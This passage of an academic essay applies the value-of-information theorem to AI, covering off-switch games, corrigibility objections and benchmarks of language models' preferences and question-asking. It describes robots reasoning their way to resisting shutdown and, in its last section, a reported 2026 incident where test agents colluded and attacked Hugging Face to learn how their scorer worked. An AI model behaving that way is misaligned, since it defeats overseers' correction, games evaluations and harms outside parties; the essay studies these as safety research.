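The bias can be very small. Suppose that Sia's desires for the three outcomes with the test, and for the same three outcomes without it, are six independent draws from one normal distribution. If the only plans available were those that ignore the result, the chance that Sia prefers to test would be 50%. The two additional plans raise it only to about 51%. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so a weak or strict tendency to seek power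 could survive. Here a tendency to seek information does survive, but almost half of these agents would strictly prefer not to take a free and relevant test.

These refusals don't contradict the theorem, because information isn't free for an agent that values striking oil differently after a test. Gallow's independence assumption makes this true of almost every agent, and makes the test's effect on utility as large as the difference between oil and a dry well. That seems too strong, since an agent that wants paperclips would presumably value a million paperclips almost equally whether or not it had read a geological survey first. If the utilities with and without the test are nearly the same, the probability of testing returns to about 60%.

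Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, and suggests that cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance because Sia can't predict what she will choose afterwards. He measures how little an act leaves to chance by the square root of the sum of its outcomes' squared probabilities, which is 1 when the outcome is certain and lower when it is less certain. It is 1 for never drilling, 0.72 for always drilling, and 0.66 for each of the two plans that use the test, so the bias works against using the test. The driller's own preference differs because she cares about which outcomes are likely, not how predictable they are.

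In another of Gallow's cases, even an agent with very simple desires would pay to avoid information. Sia wants only paperclips, follows evidential decision theory, and faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which she will learn the prediction before choosing unless she pays 90 paperclips. Like the evidential agent that declined to look inside the opaque box, she knows that she would choose differently once informed. So unless she can commit herself in advance, she pays, expecting to end up with 9 paperclips rather than none. Knowing that an agent wants only paperclips is therefore not enough to predict that it will accept free information about them.

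Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false, and he finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement. Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis, but he does not argue that the goals of actual AI agents would resemble a random draw. An agent trained for a particular job may have goals that are far from random. To predict what it will try to learn, one would need to know which decisions the job involves and what the agent could find out before making them.

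## The theorem applied to an AI that can be switched off

An AI agent might want to find out what people want from it. An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it can rarely achieve the goal afterwards. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite such incentives. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that an agent unsure of its goal can have a reason to leave its off switch alone, because it can learn something about that goal from a person's decision to use the switch. They call this reasoning "exactly analogous" to the value of information theorem.

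### The person's decision as a signal

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering a plan that affects a person. It aims to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know U, the plan's utility to her. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (which has utility 0), or defer by telling her the plan and waiting for her to approve it or switch the robot off.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. The robot is an AI assistant that could book an expensive hotel for Alice, and it considers every value of U from −40 to +60 equally likely. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If the robot defers, there is a 60% chance that U is positive and Alice approves, in which case U averages 30. Otherwise she rejects the plan and the utility is 0. Deferring therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30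 = 18.

Alice's decision provides information, as the geologist's test does. The decision's two possible results form a partition, so the comparison fits the table from Good's proof.

| | Alice approves | Alice rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 18 | −8 | 10 |
| Do not book | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger entry in each column | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Deferring gives the robot the larger entry in each column, and the gain of 8 is the value of Alice's decision as information. For any beliefs about U, the gain is

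Δ = min[P(U > 0) × E(U | U > 0), P(U < 0) × E(−U | U < 0)]

This is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the plan might be good and might be bad.

Even a confident robot therefore defers. Suppose it considers every value from −10 to +90 equally likely, so it is 90% sure that Alice would want the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But the gain is now only 0.5, so any disadvantage to asking larger than that would change the robot's choice.

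### When the person makes mistakes

The calculation assumes that Alice always chooses correctly. Suppose instead that she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the value of U. Deferring is then worth 18(1 − ε) − 8ε = 18 − 26ε in the first example and 40.5 − 41ε in the second.

| Alice's error rate | Deferring, U from −40 to +60 | Deferring, U from −10 to +90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 40.5 |
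| 1% | 17.7 | 40.1 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 36.4 |
| 40% | 7.6 | 24.1 |
| Booking at once | 10 | 40 |

The unsure robot defers unless Alice errs more than about 31% of the time. Neth calculates that the confident robot stops deferring when her error rate reaches about 1.2%.

This is consistent with Good's theorem, because deferring commits the robot to following Alice's answer, while listening leaves it free to choose. Suppose the error rate is 2% and Alice rejects the confident robot's plan. The robot is now about 84% sure that she wouldn't want the hotel. But it would gain 45 units on average if she was mistaken and lose only 5 if she was right, so it still expects about 2.8 units from booking. If it could hear her answer and then choose for itself, it would always book, and hearing the answer wouldn't lower its expected utility. Similarly, the driller loses nothing by hearing the free 60% test.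 But if she had to leave the decision to a contractor who drilled only when that test was positive, her expected utility would fall from 10 to 9.6.

Mistakes matter less if people make them mainly when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the probability of a wrong answer fall as the plan gets better or worse:

P(wrong answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(|U| / β))

A larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 10, Alice has a 27% chance of error when U is 10 or −10 but only a 2% chance when U is 40 or −40. In the first example she errs about 14% of the time overall, and deferring is still worth about 16.5. If she erred at that same rate for every value of U, deferring would be worth about 14.4.

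For a robot whose beliefs about U are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the general formula

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows the plan, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is very uncertain and her decision depends strongly on U. The second is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it equally often but at random. The first term is small for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, because the car knows what it should do and the child's choices are unreliable, so the car should not offer the child an off switch.

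Designers could strengthen the robot's incentive to defer by making it less sure of what people want. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justifies is less useful, and that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of plans it can choose from.

Asking must also be free. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the game's main results require this. If interrupting Alice carried a penalty of 1 unit, the unsure robot would still ask but the confident one would not. Some later models include such penalties. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) subtracts a penalty from the value of deferring, and *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) has separate penalties for the AI's question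 and the person's oversight. Neth adds that a proposal might change Alice's preferences, in which case asking would not be free in the theorem's sense.

### A robot that has learned all it can

Deferring is valuable only while the robot can learn something from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes this decision the robot's only source of information about U. With another source, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Suppose it could work out U exactly from Alice's past bookings. It could then book only when U was positive, and expect 18 units without asking her. Deferring would add nothing, and would be worse if she ever made mistakes or if asking had a downside.

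The LessWrong article *Fully updated deference* develops this into an objection to relying on uncertainty for safety. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the objection with a robot that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer reaches for the off switch. The robot concludes that people don't want blue paperclips and considers the other two options equally likely.

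Suppose making the right product is worth 1 unit to the robot, and people would achieve 0.6 units without it. If the robot has to guess now, it expects 0.5, so it prefers to let the programmer switch it off. But if it can stay on and find out which product people want, it expects 1. The value of information now gives it a reason to resist being switched off, because it can neither learn the answer nor use it while off. A robot that foresees this has a reason to stop people from using the switch even before it has learned anything.

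If people did want one of the three products, the robot's resistance would do them little harm. But what they want may not be among the possibilities the robot considers. The robot would then pursue something they didn't want, however much it learned, and it would be as hard to stop as a robot with a fixed wrong goal.

In an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published, Russell replied that staying on to observe is itself a plan that people might object to, so an unsure robot should ask about that too. He also argued that the robot could become certain of a very bad goal only if its prior gave the true goal a probability of zero. Yudkowsky answered that the robot will stop investigating when further information is worth less than what the robot gives up to get it, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that under any learning rule people can now state, the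 robot's average guess would still be far from what people value. Russell's first reply seems right about a robot that doesn't know what people would say, but it doesn't help once the robot expects that no answer would change its mind.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of such a failure. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general model behind the off-switch game. In it, a robot tries to serve a person's goals while learning what they are.) A risky plan is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and the person knows which value is correct. A safe plan is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the robot values the risky plan at 54 when it is really worth −50. The robot does not consider that this error is possible.

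A faulty robot always chooses the risky plan, because it expects the plan to yield at least 2 units whatever the person says. The person loses 50 units in 5% of cases, which lowers her expected utility by 2.5. Even if she gained 2 units in all the other cases, she would lose overall. An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the robot values shutting down at 0.

If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe plan and switch the robot off if it disobeys. She then expects (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9. But the faulty robot may still find a way to avoid the situation in which the switch works. Carey argues more broadly that an off switch is for cases where the other safeguards have failed, whereas the proof that the robot will defer assumes that its model of the person's goals is correct.

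### How much depends on expected utility

Neth argues that the off-switch result depends on the theorem's assumptions about how the agent chooses and updates. An AI agent that followed the cautious driller's rule or had imprecise credences might refuse to learn what people want. An agent that doubted its own updating might also refuse, and Neth thinks it would have good reason to doubt it, because exact conditionalization is computationally intractable and real systems can at best approximate it.

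These objections are weaker against the original game than against versions in which the person can err. If Alice never errs, deferring gives the better of U and 0 whatever the value of U, so even a robot that doesn't maximize expected utility can see that deferring is at least as good as booking or switching itself off. If her decision takes effect automatically, the robot doesn't need to update correctly either. Neth recognizes that doubts about learning matter if the robot hears the answer and then chooses, and that misleading answers matter if it has to obey.

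When Alice can err, the robot's decision rule does matter. A robot that followed the cautious driller's rule from the first example would stop deferring at an error rate of about 26%, compared with 31% for one that maximizes expected utility. The cautious robot would then switch itself off rather than book the hotel. So a robot that refuses to defer doesn't necessarily resist shutdown.

One reply to Neth is that a robot should not always defer to people who may be mistaken. Neth accepts this for a robot with reasonable beliefs, but points out that the game was meant to spare designers from specifying correctly what people want. If deference depends on the robot's prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. A robot with a bad prior might be confident enough in a climate plan that permanently turned the sky orange to carry it out without asking anyone.

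Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic about shutdown requests in the cases that matter most. He argues that a request is credible evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, so many agents would comply once they had taken it into account. The hotel example supports him if the robot recognizes how much harm it could do. Suppose the confident robot thinks an unwanted booking would leave Alice worse off by an average of 100 units instead of 5. Booking at once is then worth 30.5, and the robot defers unless her error rate exceeds about 20%, up from 1.2%. But Carey's faulty robot sees no possible harm in its plan, so a warning would not change its choice. Thorstad thinks anyone who expects agents to ignore even emphatic warnings needs to argue that the agents will be this confused or will care little about what people want.

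### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, Alice knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. In one of their examples, an AI assistant has code for deleting files from a person's computer. The person knows which operating system version the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

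| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is to approve only if her computer runs version 2.0, for an expected utility of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about version 2.0 code, for an expected utility of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. When it asks, she can infer that it has version 2.0 code. The assistant then bypasses her half the time, although she is perfectly rational and they have the same goal.

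Garber and colleagues show an analogue of the theorem for this setting, in which giving either the person or the assistant better information never lowers the expected utility of their best joint policy. But it can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the person knows only the first digit of her version number, the assistant always asks before running code. If she knows the whole number, their expected utility rises from 1 to 4/3, but under the best policy the assistant now runs one type of code without asking.

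In the first example, the assistant could tell her which code it has. She would then make the right choice in every case, for an expected utility of 2. More generally, if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is an optimal policy. A more limited channel may not help. Garber and colleagues construct cases where letting the assistant send one more message makes it defer less.

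### Deference that doesn't rely on uncertainty

Some recent proposals would give an AI another reason to accept correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result requires an AI that is already trying to maximize a person's utility, and that building such an AI is an unsolved problem. It offers a method for modifying any goal so that an agent pursuing the modified goal will accept changes to it.

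*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a separate value that takes priority over the agent's task. In the file example, such an assistant would always ask, even though this lowers expected utility from 1.75 to 1. The paper also shows that accepting correction doesn't guarantee good outcomes, since people can give bad instructions. But as *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes, this approach doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about what people want, so the agent would still have a reason to defer after it had learned all it could.

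## Whether current AI systems behave as the theorem assumes

The robot in the off-switch game maximizes expected utility by assumption. Developers don't write a utility function or a rule for updating beliefs into a large language model. They train it on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to be useful. Companies turn these models into agents by letting them run programs, look things up and act over many steps. Whether we can use the theorem to understand these agents depends on how they choose, update their beliefs and gather information. Researchers have measured all three, though mostly in models that developers have since replaced.

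### Do their choices fit a utility function?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They showed each pair in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

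A utility function requires an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also to prefer x to z. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples broke this rule by forming a cycle. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Mazeika and colleagues then fitted utilities to the choices, treating the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

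P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time. Larger models' choices fitted this formula better.

These results show only that the models rank outcomes fairly consistently. Good's proof also assumes that they value an uncertain prospect at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by adding lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and comparing the utility they fitted to each lottery with the average for its outcomes. The gap was smaller in more capable models, even when a model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with the possible winners of an election. The test is demanding because the scale of the fitted utilities comes from how consistently a model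 chooses, not from its attitude to risk. But a model with a small average gap could still have the preferences Allais described, which can lead an agent to refuse free information.

Another result fits the theorem less well. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and larger sums up to five years later, its choices followed a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. Someone with such a curve may prefer the larger, later of two distant payments, then switch to the smaller one as it gets close. If GPT-4o made real decisions over time this way, its later choices might not follow the plan it now thinks best.

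Answering questions about preferences is also different from acting on them. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to make free-form decisions too, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. Suppose the driller chose her better act only 60% of the time, with or without the 80% test. She would expect 6 units without the test and about 7.8 with it, so the test's value would fall from 8.8 units to about 1.8.

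### Do their probabilities move as conditionalization requires?

An agent that conditionalizes can't expect its credence to drift in a particular direction, so its credences form a martingale. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used this property to test how models learn from examples in a prompt. In one experiment, they gave a model the results of 50 coin tosses, had it generate further tosses, and added each one to the prompt as if it had really happened. These generated tosses contain no new information about the coin, so on average they should leave the model's predictions unchanged.

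For example, suppose an agent starts out considering every bias equally likely and sees 15 heads in 50 tosses. Its credence in heads on the next toss is 16/52, or about 0.308. An imagined head would raise this to 0.321 and an imagined tail would lower it to 0.302. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.308.

The models included Llama 2, Mistral and several versions of GPT, up to GPT-4. Over 25 imagined tosses, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner; GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 tosses, they left that range more often. When the data were normally distributed numbers instead of coin tosses, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on a simple medical task written in words, in which the examples linked a symptom to a disease.

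Falck and colleagues concluded that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way. They acknowledge that small errors could explain some of the drift. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each toss has a 22% chance of making at least one in 25 tosses and a 63% chance in 100. The experiment also measured how the models responded to outputs they had generated themselves, which may differ from how they respond to real observations. All of the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are better treated as evidence about older systems than about current ones.

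A model's stated confidence can also be far from its actual accuracy. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, asked a model how confident it was that it could answer factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 62 percentage points. Rescaling the stated confidence with a formula fitted to earlier answers cut the gap to about 3 points.

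An agent with inaccurate credences can satisfy the theorem's assumptions and still misjudge what information is worth. Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time from memory and 80% of the time after a lookup, and the lookup reduces its reward by 10%. It should look up the answer, because its expected reward is then 0.72 instead of 0.30. But if it is 90% confident in its memory, it will answer from memory.

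### Do they ask for information that would change the act?

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems with one fact missing and had them pick from a list a question that would supply it. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to work out how many she has left. It should ask how many she started with.

The best models chose correctly on more than 90% of school mathematics problems, but on only about 50% of logic puzzles and 47% of planning problems. In the planning problems, the model had to rearrange blocks without knowing where all of them were. In some, the missing fact didn't affect the shortest plan, so the correct answer was that no question was needed. These problems therefore test whether a model can distinguish a fact that would change the plan from one that wouldn't, like the driller's 80% and 60% tests.

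The models scored low at choosing the right question even on puzzles they could solve when given all the facts. When Li and colleagues counted only those puzzles, scores hardly changed in logic. They rose in planning, but the best was still only 54%.

The models also often failed to notice that anything was missing. In another test, about 42% of the planning problems lacked a necessary fact, in which case the models could answer "not sure". Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and an early Gemini reasoning model gave that answer less than 5% of the time. An agent that doesn't recognize its own uncertainty has no reason to look for information, even if it would use that information well. Li and colleagues ran their tests between June 2024 and March 2025, so newer models may do better.

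*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studied 42 people and three models, Llama-4-Scout, GPT-4o and GPT-5, in a version of Battleship where players chose their own questions and then had to act on the answers. Each player had up to 40 shots at ships hidden on an eight-by-eight grid. Before any shot, the player could ask a yes-or-no question of a partner who saw the whole board, with a limit of 15 questions per game.

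Grand and colleagues scored each question by its expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the board, measured in bits. If the player gives "yes" a probability p, and the partner answers wrongly with probability ε, the gain is

H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). With an error rate of 10%, a question with an even chance of "yes" gains 0.53 bits. A question whose answer the player already knows gains 0. Such redundant questions made up 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's, but people and GPT-5 rarely asked them.

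Asking a redundant question is a clear mistake when the number of questions is limited, but a large information gain doesn't guarantee that a question is useful. The 60% test would give the driller about 0.03 bits of information about the oil but is worth nothing to her. The 80% test would give 0.27 bits both to her and to the agent that wants the land untouched, but only she could use the result.

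The same gap between information and value appeared in the game. Grand and colleagues wrote a program that picked the most informative of several questions a model proposed. The two weaker models gained much more information this way, but their scores rose by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards hits and penalizes wasted shots. When the program also calculated where to shoot and when to ask, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76, slightly above GPT-5's 0.72 without the program. The weaker models apparently couldn't use the answers well when choosing where to shoot, whereas Good's proof assumes that an agent makes the best use of what it learns. A model combined with a suitable program may therefore come much closer to the theorem's assumptions than the model alone, at least in a game whose possibilities the program can sample.

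The stronger players asked fewer questions and kept some for later in the game. People and GPT-5 used about eight questions a game, while the weaker models used 14 or 15, and Llama-4-Scout tended to ask all of them at the start. Saving some questions is sensible because the player can use the results of earlier shots to choose them. But questions didn't count as shots, so a player who finished with seven unused passed up free information, unless they already knew where the ships were. Asking fewer questions therefore doesn't by itself show that a player knows when to stop. A better test would penalize each question and vary the penalty.

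### Do they respond to the price?

Ding and colleagues ran tests of this kind. In the simplest, one of several boxes contains a prize, and the agent knows the probability for each box. It can guess at once or check a box first, but each check multiplies the prize's value by γ. With two boxes, one check shows where the prize is, so checking first is worth γ times the prize's original value. Guessing at once is worth that value times the probability of the more likely box. An agent that gives one box a probability of 0.7 should therefore check if γ is 0.9 and guess if γ is 0.6.

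Ding and colleagues extend this rule to any number of boxes, but it isn't always optimal with more than two. If three boxes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and γ is 0.6, their rule is to check, even though checking is worth 0.48 and guessing is worth 0.50. The difference is small, and the experiment still shows whether a model takes account of both the probabilities and how much checking reduces the reward. Even Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons step by step, could follow the rule when it was given the probabilities.

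The models did worse when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. In one task, they could look up the answer to a question or rely on memory. In another, they had to write code to read a data file without knowing its format, and could either check the format first or run the code and see whether it worked. Each check or run reduced the reward. Neither agents that relied on a prompt alone nor agents trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward, behaved optimally. Adding estimated probabilities to the prompt made the agents' choices more sensitive to the situation. They could apparently weigh uncertainty against the reward they would lose by checking, but often didn't have a good enough estimate of the uncertainty.

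The result for reinforcement learning is important because the reward in training already took the price of information into account. An agent might still fail to learn the right rule. Suppose that training repeatedly offers an agent the driller's decision and the 80% test at a price of 2 units. The agent could learn to calculate what the test is worth, or it could learn always to order it. Either way, it gains 6.8 units from the test each time, so the reward doesn't favour one over the other. If the price then rises to 10 units, or if the geologist offers only the 60% test, an agent that calculates will stop ordering, while one that learned the habit will carry on.

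Some deployed agents seem to have fixed habits. Ding and colleagues mention that ChatGPT's Deep Research tool always asked one round of clarifying questions before searching, and that the coding agent SWE-agent started by reading the existing code. Such routines may be worthwhile on average even if they don't depend on whether the information is useful in a given case. An agent can therefore ask many questions without having the credences or utilities the theorem assumes. These experiments also illustrate that an agent that responds correctly to prices in the box game may fail to do so when reading files.

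### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their apparent motive. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI to examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

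Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to complete as instructed. They had found another way to produce the answers, but believed that the automated scorer would also check their method. METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answers.

This looks like instrumental information-seeking. The agents were already confident that solving the tasks properly was impossible, so learning how to do it would have been worth little to them, but learning about the scorer could have changed what they submitted. OpenAI had not set up the check they feared, so learning the truth would have changed their plans. It's less clear that they stopped once searching was no longer useful. Activity fell after the attack had produced little useful information about the scorer, but many of the agents' runs had also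 ended by then, for reasons METR could not establish.

Other details suggest that trained habits contributed. More than 90% of the agents that had been communicating for some hours quickly joined in. According to METR, they recognized that the attack was outside their task, but thought the research would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances in order to get information for the others, which would make little sense for an agent that valued only its own score. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration in some cases. METR did not investigate how training had led to the behaviour.

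Both were probably involved. Training may have made the agents persistent in pursuing a passing score and ready to help one another, while their reasoning about the task led them to investigate the scorer. An agent can behave this way without having exact credences or maximizing expected utility. It need only be trying to pass a test, realize that it doesn't know how the test is marked, and give too little weight to the harm done in finding out. The case therefore shows that agents can go to great lengths for information they think they need, but not that they seek knowledge in general.

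The records are also limited as evidence, because METR relied heavily on another AI model to read the transcripts and found that it made errors and often adopted the agents' point of view. A more direct test would be to repeat the tasks after telling some agents exactly how the scorer worked. If agents sought this information only to use it, the agents given it should stop investigating the scorer. METR could not run this test with the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack.
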